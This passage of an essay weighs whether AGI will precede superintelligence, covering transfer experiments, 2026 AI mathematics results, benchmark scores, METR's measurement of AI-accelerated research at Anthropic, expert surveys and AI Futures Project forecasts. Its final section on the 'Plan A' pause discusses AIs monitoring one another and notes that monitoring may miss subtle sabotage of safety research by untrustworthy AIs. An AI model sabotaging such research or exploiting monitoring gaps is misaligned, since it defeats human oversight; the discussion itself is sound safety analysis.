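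The data partly fit this explanation. Zhu found that release date accounted for about half of the variation in the dominant factor. After he adjusted every score for release date, the factor's share of the benchmarks' shared variance fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, although the margin of error includes no fall at all. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, adjusted for model size instead, using 19 reasoning tasks. The average correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48, and the largest eigenvalue fell from 11.70 to 9.34, or from 62% to 49% of the variance.

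A fair amount of correlation remains after these adjustments. Some of it may be transfer, but models of the same size can also differ in training data quality or training time, and either difference would affect many scores at once. Only an experiment that changes the training in one domain and keeps the rest the same can separate these causes.

Correlations also don't show whether a model is above or below human level. Suppose typical human level is 100 in both mathematics and management, and three models score 200, 210 and 220 in mathematics and 20, 21 and 22 in management. The correlation is again perfect, yet every model is far above human level in mathematics and far below it in management. The savant systems that Schneider describes could therefore exist, and last a long time, even if there is a strong general factor.

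### From small models to more capable systems

The controlled experiments are better evidence of transfer than the leaderboards, but the models in them are small by current standards. Most have between 7 and 20 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and the further training used tens of thousands of problems. Ren and colleagues found that stronger models transfer more, which gives some reason to expect more transfer in larger systems. Larger systems could also show less transfer, because a system that already has good reasoning habits has less to gain from training that teaches them.

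The choice of tests is a more serious limit. All of them are short tasks with checkable answers, and none shows how mathematics training affects a system's ability to run a firm for two years. The base models had also been trained on text about nearly every subject before the experiments began. Testing transfer to a truly unfamiliar domain would require training a large model from scratch on data that excludes that domain, which would be very expensive.

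Even so, the results count against the view that every skill needs its own practice, since an arithmetic game improved a model's science. They also count against the view that skill in reasoning spreads everywhere, because mathematics training would then have done more for logic. At the rates Huan and colleagues measured, a system trained hard on AI research would soon become a better programmer and scientist, but could stay bad at something like following instructions until its developers worked on that directly. They probably would, since customers notice such weaknesses. The system would then become more general through that deliberate work, rather than as a side effect of its research ability.

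## What the systems of 2026 can do, and how much AI research they do

The leading AI systems of late 2026 have uneven abilities, as we would expect from the transfer experiments. They have solved mathematical problems that specialists had failed to solve for generations, but they still fail at many multi-step office tasks. AI companies also use these systems for a growing share of their own research, so we can start to ask whether AI is taking over that research before it becomes generally competent.

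### The mathematical results

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, on 372 open problems from most areas of mathematics. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI claims to have fully solved 63% of these problems and solved special cases of another 27%. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, so it claims full solutions to roughly 6% of them. Each result took about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing, which the paper very roughly estimates cost $100 to $1,000.

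For 42% of the results, OpenAI supplied complete proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. SiliconANGLE (2026), covering ten earlier OpenAI results, explains that this check removes the need to trust the model, but that a mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem. According to Leech and colleagues, nobody had confirmed this for the new proofs four days after the October release. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because of a sign error (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). The error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also repaired 14 more, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level.

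People understand some of these proofs much better than others. The best-known October manuscript concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, says that all the nontrivial zeros have a real part of exactly 1/2. The manuscript proves the weaker statement that none has a real part above 7/8. It comes with a Lean proof, and human experts have also worked through the argument, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026). OpenAI also released a proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a central problem in geometry. The number theorist Dongryul Kim said that this result had simplified his own work, but that he didn't know whether anyone understood the proof. Nobody had verified it by late November, according to 72news.ru's *FT* (2026).

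A proof can pass a computer check even when people can't follow it. In September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which is about the equations of fluid motion. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge then found that the proof in Lean, a language for computer-checkable proofs, didn't match the accompanying paper. Hansen still thinks the Lean code contains a real solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. OpenAI later claimed to have solved the first half of another famous problem by proving that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, is mathematically sound. A committee of five physicists checked that the Lean version matched the problem and said on 10 November that it was satisfied. The committee doesn't claim to fully understand the 1,147-page written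 proof, which OpenAI hasn't published, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*.

Then, on 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis itself. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* reports that the proof is 17 million lines of Lean and that independent mathematicians confirmed every step with several proof-checking programs. In a letter in thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge writes that he guided the work to the right starting point by combining two quite different ideas in a simplified setting, and that Claude far outpaced him near the end.

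These results are relevant to Lerchner's abstraction barrier, the supposed inability of current models to form fundamentally new concepts. In March, according to Understanding AI, the mathematician Terence Tao said that proving the Riemann hypothesis would probably require either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. Alpöge's account sounds more like a new connection. Ana Caraiani of Imperial College London called the proof largely a victory for human mathematics, because it rests on structures that people built. The weaker October result made two existing methods compatible, and the Yang–Mills proof extended techniques from the 1980s.

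So the barrier may exist, but if a system can settle the Riemann hypothesis by connecting existing ideas, the barrier rules out much less research than one might expect. Human mathematicians also mostly build on existing structures, and it's hard to say what a fundamentally new concept would look like.

### Where the same systems do worse

Scores are much lower when every model gets the same problems and a fixed budget. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom) tests AI on 68 conjectures that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or studied, all of them open in August 2026. A model gets one attempt at each, with a budget of $300, a limit of 72 hours and no internet access, and must write a complete proof or disproof in Lean. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model of September, solved two of the 68 (3%).

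Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) records that people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems in one way or another by 29 October. Many of the solutions came from OpenAI's October release. That is a large change in two months, though OpenAI used an unreleased model and didn't have to follow the benchmark's rules.

A typical person would solve none of these problems, because Thomas Bloom chose ones whose solution would deserve a paper in a high-level journal. A score of 3%, with 66 problems unsolved, is therefore compatible with being an AGI, but it counts against a claim to be a superintelligence by the standard of Genewein and colleagues if a large group of experts could solve more of the problems in the same time.

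Ordinary office work is a more likely place to find abilities below human level. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* gives these scores for Astra:

| Test | What the model has to do | Score |
|---|---|---|
| OSWorld 2.0 | operate a computer | 72.6% |
| Agents' Last Exam | realistic office tasks | 59.3% |
| AutomationBench | automate a workflow of several steps | 41.4% |

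These scores put Astra below human level only if typical workers would do better on the same tasks. That seems likely for some of the tasks, but a fair comparison would require testing people too.

Small errors also add up over a long task. If a model gets each step right 95% of the time, and its mistakes are independent, it finishes a 20-step task without a mistake only 36% of the time. The same model would score 95% on a test that gave credit for each correct step. A model can therefore have a high average score and still fail to finish most tasks correctly, and employers usually care about finished work. At 99% per step, the model would finish 82% of the tasks without a mistake, so a small gain in reliability can look like a sudden jump in usefulness.

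AI ability is uneven even across technical subjects. Astra leads on mathematics benchmarks but not on software engineering, according to a September analysis in Epoch AI's *AI in math*. It is very strong at computer security, where it scored 100% on a test of building exploits and found two previously unknown flaws in Google's V8 browser engine. PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that a later model, GPT-6 Cyber, found 81 unknown high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser.

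A computer can tell whether a proof or an exploit works. This fits the expectation of Cunningham and colleagues that progress would be fastest where a computer can easily check the answer. Office tasks are harder to check, because a spreadsheet can be complete and still not be what the manager wanted.

### Scoring a whole capability profile

*A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, scores an AI system's full range of cognitive abilities against those of a well-educated adult. The score covers ten domains, each worth 10% of the total. The domains come from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from a long history of human test results. The theory divides intelligence into abilities such as reasoning, working memory and visual processing.

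GPT-5's total of 57% combines very uneven scores. It got full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, but zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning from new experience. GPT-4 had also scored zero there, so the total more than doubled without any gain in that score.

The equal weights are open to the objection Chilson and Schwitzgebel raise against any single number. A system with full marks in nine domains and zero in memory storage would score 90%, which sounds close to AGI. But it would be like an employee who starts every morning with no memory of the day before, and for many jobs that would matter much more than a tenth of the total.

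The scale also stops at the level of a well-educated adult. GPT-5 reached the maximum score in mathematics in 2025, and a system that could prove the Riemann hypothesis would get the same score. The scale can therefore help to date the start of an AGI stage, but not its end. GPT-5 is more than a year older than the newest systems, so its score of zero for memory may not apply to them.

### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

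When OpenAI launched Astra on 3 September, some people claimed that AGI had arrived. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that people might look back on Astra as the model that marked the creation of AGI. OpenAI did not claim this in its launch materials, and a few days earlier its chief executive, Sam Altman, had called AGI "a very poorly defined term". Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, then declared that AGI had arrived, without defining the term.

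The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus answered that such announcements confuse the debate unless they define AGI. Expansión's *“La AGI ha llegado”: Jensen Huang, CEO de Nvidia, desata el debate* (2026) reports that he thinks Astra doesn't meet the conventional definitions, because it shows important progress in areas such as programming but no general competence. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that ARC Prize doesn't regard Astra's high score on its puzzles as proof of AGI either.

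Much of the disagreement goes away once we fix a definition:

| Definition of AGI | Whether Astra meets it |
|---|---|
| Schneider's weak sense, which includes dogs and octopuses: combines information from different subjects and responds flexibly | Yes, and so did the chatbots of early 2025 |
| OpenAI's charter: highly autonomous and better than humans at most economically valuable work | Doubtful, given the 41.4% on workflows |
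| At least typical human level on nearly all cognitive tasks | Unknown, since no set of tests covers nearly all of them |
| Hendrycks and colleagues: a well-educated adult's level in all ten domains | Only if it has the long-term memory that GPT-5 lacked |
| Schneider's strict AGI: indistinguishable from a normal human on ordinary tasks | No, because it is far too good at some of them |

Brockman and Marcus could therefore agree on everything Astra can do and still disagree about whether it is an AGI. In the third row, the facts are missing too. Two people who both define AGI as typical human ability on nearly all cognitive tasks might disagree about Astra because nobody has let it manage a firm for two years and compared the results with those of ordinary managers.

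The dispute also shows a practical problem with waiting for AGI as a warning. Governments that had planned to act once everyone agreed that AGI existed would still be waiting, because well-informed people disagree about whether Astra qualifies, even though it is a public model with published scores. Yet less than three months after Astra's launch, AI had helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis.

### How much AI research AI does

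Anthropic has tried to measure how much of its own AI research Claude does. By its index, Claude led less than 1% of the work in February 2026 and 26% in August. Campbell (2026) also reports the 26% figure in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. People still supervise the work that Claude leads. Anthropic's own models rated who was leading, so the percentages may be too high. A constant bias could hardly explain so large a rise, but a newer model might credit Claude with leading more of the work.

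The share of the work that Claude does differs from how much it speeds up the research. If the 26% refers to working time, and Claude does its part instantly while people do the rest at their old pace, the research would take 74% as long as before, making it about 1.35 times as fast. To double the pace in this way, Claude would have to do half of the work.

OpenAI announced on 6 September that it had built an "automated research intern". The company uses the term for a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct it and set the priorities. But people still had to intervene in over half of its successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. Such a system can be very useful, though a laboratory that relied on it would still need human researchers.

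Kirgis and colleagues studied less clearly defined research in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a major AI conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors judged the results and rejected both. A further run on one of the papers, with GPT-5.6 Sol, ended similarly.

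Two papers are a very small sample, and researchers who have already answered a question may judge another answer harshly. The models are also older than Astra. But the pattern matches what happened in mathematics. The systems do best when someone has already chosen the problem and a clear test shows whether they have solved it. The open-ended part of research, deciding what is worth finding out and whether a result is convincing, still seems to depend on people.

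Mathematicians also appear to use AI mostly as a helper. According to Epoch AI, 25% of new mathematics preprints in August acknowledged using AI, up from 4% in April, but only 6% credited it with a substantial contribution to the research.

### METR's measurements at Anthropic

The self-improvement loop depends on how much this help speeds up AI progress. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for that speedup, which Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. AI capabilities must be progressing at twice the fastest rate the company sustained before AI contributed much to AI research, and automated research must plausibly be the cause. Anthropic meets the threshold if it either observes or expects such a doubling.

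Assessments of where Anthropic stood changed a lot during 2026. In May METR (2026), a Berkeley nonprofit that assesses risks from AI, agreed that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of this kind, partly because nobody had publicly reported the model automating any key area of research. In August Anthropic reported that its models still hadn't reached the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the July models posed little catastrophic risk, but says they may plausibly have crossed the threshold already.

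METR then published the most detailed outside measurement so far, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its researchers spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff. They used Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmark scores, and included three internal models more capable than any the public has seen. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Allowing for other uncertainties, METR thinks the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3.

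METR ruled out faster growth in computing power as the cause of the acceleration. New staff, new data or a research breakthrough might have started it, but METR doesn't think they can explain why it has lasted. According to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. If that means 80% of the increase above the old pace, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times its old level.

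The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate how much the models have improved overall. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look faster by comparison. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* describes both problems. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgment. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He said the details were commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster.

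Anthropic's staff gave a much higher estimate of AI's help. In informal polls and interviews, people using the best internal model said that it made them about 12 times as productive on average. People may simply overestimate this, but both figures could also be right. If AI made 52% of the work 12 times as fast and left the rest unchanged, the total time would fall to

$$0.48 + \frac{0.52}{12} \approx 0.52$$

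of what it was, which is a speed-up of about 1.9. The unchanged part could include waiting for experiments to finish, or decisions that researchers still make themselves. METR didn't see evidence of bottlenecks big enough to prevent further progress, but a bottleneck can slow research without stopping it.

On 10 November Anthropic told prospective investors that it had met the threshold. According to Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, it based this claim on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models. A day earlier, Anthropic had written that it didn't think its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had met the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain. As Zinner says, both statements can be true, because the earlier one is about a single model and the statement to investors is about where the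 research is heading.

### Whether the loop sustains itself

In September, two months before METR's findings, Cunningham and colleagues judged that the loop wasn't yet strong enough to keep accelerating by itself, because research productivity was rising by about 9% per index point and needed to rise by 15%.

METR's result doesn't refute this, because progress can become twice as fast without speeding up any further. Suppose a company used to gain 10 index points a year, and AI assistance raises that to 20. If better models don't add much more help, the company will keep gaining 20 points a year. If each year's models double the pace again, it will gain 40 the next year and 80 the year after. Cotra calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. METR does find that AI's contribution has grown, but one year of data from one company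 isn't enough to show whether the acceleration will compound.

The productivity gains reported in staff polls may be close to the threshold that Cunningham and colleagues set. People using the internal model in October reported about twice the productivity gain they had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. If productivity grows 15% per index point, it doubles in about five points, and at 9% it doubles in about eight. So the reported gains would exceed the threshold if the internal model was less than five points better. Informal polls are weak evidence, though, and people who feel they are working twice as fast may not be producing twice as much useful research.

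### Research first, or everything together

The systems that do AI research today are general-purpose models. Anthropic's researchers, for example, use models from the same Claude family that customers use for other work. Nobody seems to be building a narrow research system that could in theory reach superintelligence without AGI. If current development continues, developers will reach superintelligence by improving general-purpose models, which makes it more likely that they will build AGI first.

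But AI is already speeding up AI research at Anthropic, while it remains unclear whether any system is an AGI. So the loop could begin without general competence across nearly all tasks, because people supply what the systems lack. According to McCandlish's summary, METR concludes that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. This evidence supports a weak version of the research-first view, in which partly automated research comes before AGI. The rejected papers in the study by Kirgis and colleagues are a reason to doubt that *fully* automated research can also come first.

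Commenting on the Riemann proof, Yudkowsky said he expects the methods behind it to make AI very good at anything people can definitely test, including, unfortunately, improving AI. If he is right, AI research could become almost fully automated while AI improves much more slowly at tasks without a clear test. Understanding AI describes how models might then solve the hardest problems in mathematics but struggle to plan a wedding.

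Astra's scores already point a little in that direction. From GPT-5.6 Sol to Astra, the shortfall from a perfect score on OSWorld 2.0 shrank by only a fifth, from 34.3% to 27.4%, while scores on ARC-AGI-3's puzzles rose about eightfold. The comparison is rough, because a model has less room to improve on a test where it already does fairly well. Astra also took about 40 minutes per computer task, down from 75 for its predecessor, so office skills are improving in ways the score doesn't show.

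METR's index mostly leaves out domains with slow feedback, so the doubling METR found in the pace of progress doesn't show whether AI is also improving faster in those domains. Finding out would require tracking how well successive models do jobs such as running a business for a year. If progress on those jobs has also doubled in speed, general competence is arriving along with automated research. If it hasn't, the systems will be excellent AI researchers for some time before they are AGIs, and the faster research will do little to bring AGI sooner.

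## What experts forecast and what developers say they are building

Most published dates for AGI and superintelligence come from surveys, forecasting models and developers, because nobody has yet tracked how well successive AI models run a business for a year. Many of these sources assume that AGI will come first.

### Surveys of researchers

Müller and Bostrom sent their poll to four groups, and 170 of 549 people replied (31%). The questionnaire told respondents to assume that machines would reach human level at some point. These were the median probabilities they gave for far superior machines within two and thirty years after that:

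| Group | Replies | Within 2 years | Within 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 10% | 60% |
| Participants in two conferences on AGI | 72 of 111 | 15% | 90% |
| Members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of 250 | 5% | 55% |
| The 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 5% | 50% |
| All | 170 of 549 | 10% | 75% |

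The overall figure of 75% depends a lot on who replied. People from the AGI conferences sent 42% of the replies and were by far the most confident, while the most-cited authors saw an even chance that thirty years would be enough.

The answers can't confirm that AGI will come first, because the question assumes it. Someone who expected AI to go straight from savant systems to superintelligence could at best have answered that there was a 100% chance of superintelligence within two years, which is the same answer someone who expected an eighteen-month AGI stage would have given.

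People who rejected the idea may also have skipped the survey. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus refused to take part and called the questionnaire biased. Müller and Bostrom then pressed 28 people who hadn't replied, but only three answered, too few to show whether skeptics were underrepresented.

The poll is now mainly of historical interest because most of the experts didn't foresee how AI would develop over the following decade. It asked which research approaches might contribute most to human-level machines and let respondents choose several. Only 39.6% chose artificial neural networks, the technology behind today's leading systems, while 47.9% chose cognitive science. Their views on what happens after AGI therefore deserve limited weight.

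AI Impacts asked a similar question in 2016. The median respondent gave a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than humans at all tasks within two years of reaching human level, the same figure as in the earlier poll. Both questions placed human-level AI before superintelligence. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reused almost all the questions from its 2016 and 2022 surveys.

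*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance that unaided machines would outperform humans at every possible task by 2047, 13 years earlier than in the 2022 survey. This threshold is well above AGI, since a system could match typical people at nearly everything and still do worse than the best of them. The 2047 date is therefore not a forecast of when an AGI stage would begin.

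In the same survey, the 50% date for machines being able to do all human occupations was 2116, which is 69 years later than the date for machines beating people at every task. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that beat people at every task should be able to do every occupation too. If a change in wording can move the answer that much, surveys like this are a poor way to find out whether AGI would come two years before superintelligence or ten.

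### The AI Futures Project's milestones

Some forecasters divide the path into smaller steps. The AI Futures Project, a research group headed by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, has a model that predicts when AI will reach a series of milestones. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) describes the current version, which the group has updated twice since. The main milestones are, in order:

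| Milestone | What AI can do |
|---|---|
| Automated coder | An AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding |
| Full automation of AI research | AI can do AI research without human researchers |
| Top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) | AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
| Superintelligence | AI is much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks |

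General competence comes late in this sequence, after AI has taken over AI research. The AI Futures Project uses "AGI" to mean TED-AI, a much higher standard than matching a typical human. A system could become an AGI in the usual sense well before it became TED-AI, and the model gives no date for that earlier point.

Part of the order follows from the definitions, which rule out superintelligence before TED-AI. Coding and AI research are cognitive tasks, so a TED-AI could almost certainly do them. The forecasts are mainly useful for estimating how long each step takes.

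The group's members disagree about that. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* gives the January dates for TED-AI of Kokotajlo and his colleague Eli Lifland. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives their dates for the automated coder and reports that they had moved TED-AI forward by about a year and a half. Their medians, the dates by which they thought each milestone had a 50% chance of having arrived, were roughly these:

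| | January 2026 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo: automated coder | late 2029 | mid-2028 |
| Kokotajlo: TED-AI | December 2030 | mid-2029 |
| Lifland: automated coder | early 2032 | mid-2030 |
| Lifland: TED-AI | January 2035 | mid-2033 |

In August the group said its forecasts had moved slightly earlier. A reader commenting on *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), a forum copy of the August post, put Kokotajlo's median for TED-AI less than two and a half years away, which means before early 2029. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising an interview with him, report that he expects full automation of AI research by the end of 2028. Together, these dates suggest Kokotajlo expects AI to be as good as top experts at virtually everything within months of taking over AI research.

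However, subtracting one median from another doesn't necessarily give the median gap. Suppose three futures are equally likely. In the first, the automated coder arrives in 2028 and TED-AI in 2035. In the second, they arrive in 2030 and 2031, and in the third, in 2040 and 2041. The median dates are 2030 and 2035, which are five years apart, but the median gap is one year. The dates above are therefore only a rough guide to how long the forecasters expect each step to take.

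### How much the dates depend on shared assumptions

For the August update, AI Futures Project used three methods to date the automated coder. One extrapolates the length of coding tasks that AI can complete, another the revenue of the leading AI company, and a third the "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. An uplift of 1 means that AI doesn't help at all, so the method assumes that the uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. If the uplift is $u_0$ now, doubles (less the 1) every $d$ months and has to reach $u_1$, the wait is

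$$t = d \,\log_2 \frac{u_1 - 1}{u_0 - 1}$$

Kokotajlo estimates a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and a required uplift of 20. These figures give a wait of $5 \log_2 19$, or about 21 months, from August 2026 to about May 2028. The current uplift is very uncertain, and Kokotajlo treats 1.04 as something like a lower bound. Starting from 1.04 would lengthen the wait to about 44 months and move the date to the spring of 2030. AI's present contribution would then be 25 times smaller, but the date moves by less than two years because exponential growth makes up the difference quickly. The forecast therefore relies heavily on growth staying exponential.

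The three methods gave nearly the same date, which struck Kokotajlo and made him somewhat more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same few people chose the inputs for all three. They tried not to look at the results while choosing, with one disclosed exception, but admit they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views.

All three methods also concern coding. To get from coding to TED-AI, the model relies on an assumption about how general ability rises as AI gets better at AI research, and the group calls this part of its model very rough. If Reed is right that many skills need practice in the real world, TED-AI could arrive long after AI research is fully automated, and none of the three methods would show the delay.

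The forecasters adjust for things the model leaves out. In January Lifland put TED-AI a year and a half earlier than the model's estimate, because the model left out AI's effects on hardware research and the wider economy. In August the group added the time needed to train a new model with improved methods, which lowered the forecast probability of very fast progress. Brendan Halstead, the third forecaster, allowed for unknown obstacles by setting a minimum of six months between the automated coder and TED-AI in a quarter of his simulations. These corrections are sensible, but they are personal judgments and don't test whether research ability turns into general ability.

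The forecasts have also changed a great deal. Kokotajlo's median for AGI was about 2070 in 2018, 2030 by late 2020 and 2027 by late 2022. It then moved later, to the end of 2030, before moving earlier again this year. Revising a forecast in response to evidence is reasonable, but a date that has moved by decades can't support precise claims about a gap of one year. Since August the group has also said explicitly that its dates assume progress as fast as is technically feasible, so a slowdown imposed by a government wouldn't prove them wrong.

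### What developers say they are aiming at

Superintelligence could arrive without a visible AGI stage if a company chose to release nothing on the way. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, started Safe Superintelligence in 2024 with roughly that plan. The company described itself as a "straight-shot" laboratory whose only product would be a safe superintelligence, and argued that this would protect its work from short-term commercial pressure.

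A straight shot in this sense skips products but not necessarily levels of ability. The company could still build an AGI in its laboratory, study it for a year and carry on to superintelligence. The passage reading might then be true inside the company, while the public went from ordinary chatbots to superintelligence without warning.

Sutskever has since softened the plan. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that he might change it, partly because he saw value in people seeing powerful AI out in the world. Even with a straight shot, he expected to release the system gradually. He also criticised the term AGI, arguing that a human being isn't an AGI because people lack a huge amount of knowledge and rely on learning as they go. He compared the system he has in mind to a brilliant fifteen-year-old who doesn't know much yet but can learn any job.

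Such a learner might not be an AGI at first but, if it learned fast enough, could be superintelligent soon afterwards. This is probably the most plausible way for a developer to skip a noticeable AGI stage. However, the system would still need somewhere to learn medicine, law and management, and a gradual release would give people time to watch it learn.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in 2023 that the first AGI would be just one point on a continuum of intelligence. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) quotes a later statement that OpenAI was setting its sights on "superintelligence in the true sense of the word". It also reports that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years. These statements fit the usual order, in which AGI comes before superintelligence, but they describe what the companies intend to build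 and don't show that AGI must come first.

Some developers use "superintelligence" to describe systems that excel in a single field. In November 2025 Microsoft's AI division announced that it would pursue "humanist superintelligence", which would serve people within set limits, and named medical diagnosis as an early goal. A system that was superb only at diagnosis would be a narrow superhuman system like AlphaFold rather than a superintelligence. The diagnostic system that Microsoft had presented earlier that year coordinated general-purpose language models. If that is typical, even companies that aim at one field may depend on general models.

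All these companies have commercial reasons to talk as they do. A company with a chatbot can attract investors by saying that AGI is close, and one without a product can do so by promising something more advanced than its rivals' chatbots. Kokotajlo and colleagues warn against dismissing such talk as hype, and they think superintelligence could plausibly arrive soon. But a company's choice between "AGI" and "superintelligence" is weak evidence about technology. Both terms can describe the same planned system, and a company may switch from one to the other because investors have got used to the first. The models a company trains and releases are better evidence, and so far the leading companies have released a series of general-purpose models.

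### The advice to reach AGI first

Some people who discuss whether AGI will come before superintelligence are recommending that order rather than claiming it is inevitable. Their advice to plan for a long AGI stage makes sense only if developers could rush through that stage or miss it.

The most detailed recent version is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a July 2026 scenario that the group calls "Plan A". It is a recommendation, not a forecast. In the scenario, the American and Chinese governments together delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. AI development continues slowly and in the open, then pauses in the mid-2030s at the level of top human experts.

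The main reason to pause there, and not earlier, is that AI systems of that level could help make their successors safe. Under the plan in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, developers first have independently trained AIs monitor one another while teams of testers keep trying to break the safeguards. They then use better training, and tools for inspecting a model's inner workings, to produce expert-level AIs that are honest and cooperative, even if nobody can guarantee this in every situation. Vast numbers of these AIs work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people want, until they can design systems whose safety people can understand or even prove. If they don't succeed, the pause can go on indefinitely.

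This is a good argument for having an AGI stage and making it last. One year of research with a million expert-level AI assistants might achieve more than ten years of research by humans alone. People would also get many of the benefits of advanced AI during the pause, which makes the pause easier to defend politically. Kokotajlo told Semafor that his group are "not exactly de-growthers", but that people have to avoid the risks to enjoy the growth.

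The plan's pause at TED-AI would come after the full automation of AI research, so the world would already have AI that could do all the research needed to go further. Anyone who broke the agreement might need only months to build a superintelligence. Pausing earlier, while AI research still depended on people, would leave more time to catch a violation, but the AIs would be less help with safety.

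The plan also uses AIs that may not be trustworthy to find out how to make AI trustworthy. Monitoring them should catch crude sabotage, but is less likely to catch a subtle mistake in research that no human fully understands, especially if all the AIs make it. Kokotajlo thinks the alignment problem can probably be solved, but not in three months, and he doubts that people will solve it in time.

One alternative is never to build superintelligence. In *Executive summary*, hardlyworking1 explains that the plan's creators reject a permanent pause because they think it would almost certainly collapse within years or decades, and that a secret project might build superintelligence in the meantime. A pause at AGI also carries the risk of a secret project, and the risk may be greater because the project would start with far better tools. Other critics oppose any pause. Semafor reports that accelerationists,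 who want AI to advance as fast as possible, dismiss the idea that superintelligence would inevitably destroy humanity. But a substantial chance of disaster would be enough to justify a pause, even if disaster weren't inevitable.

Sutskever's original plan suggests a different objection, that releasing AGI could make a careful pause harder. Each product earns money for the next one and shows competitors what is possible, so a company that sells an AGI may find it harder to stop than one that never sold anything. But outsiders can't test a system they don't know about. Governments could get some of the benefits of both release and secrecy by letting independent evaluators study an expert-level system before anyone sells it.

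Drexler's AI services are another way to get help from AI without building an AGI. Governments could encourage specialised tools for medicine, energy and safety research, and discourage systems that combine all these abilities. This policy would avoid some of the danger of a general agent, but it would be hard to enforce if general models remain the cheapest way to build the tools.
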